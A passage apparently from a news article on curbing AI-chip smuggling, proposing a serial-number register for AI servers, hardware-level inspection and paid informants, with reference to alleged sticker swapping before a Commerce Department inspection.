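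A register of serial numbers would address the problem more directly. Within days of Bloomberg's report, Gigabyte matched a sale in Malaysia to documents in Shanghai without any customs record. If makers gave regulators the serial number and first buyer of every AI server, investigators could check numbers from Chinese tenders, loan papers or repair shops against one list. The register could stay confidential to protect ordinary customers. Serial-number stickers can be moved to other machines, however, so an inspector would have to switch the servers on and read the numbers from the hardware. Prosecutors allege that Sun helped to move stickers onto replica servers before a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025.

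Paying informants may be cheaper than any of these. Warehouse workers, clerks and drivers see the goods, so a false description on the waybill does not fool them. Erich Grunewald, who researches chip smuggling, told The Wire China that the person who reported the New Jersey warehouse did so "out of the goodness of their heart". A bill introduced in Congress in 2025 would strengthen the incentives for whistleblowers.
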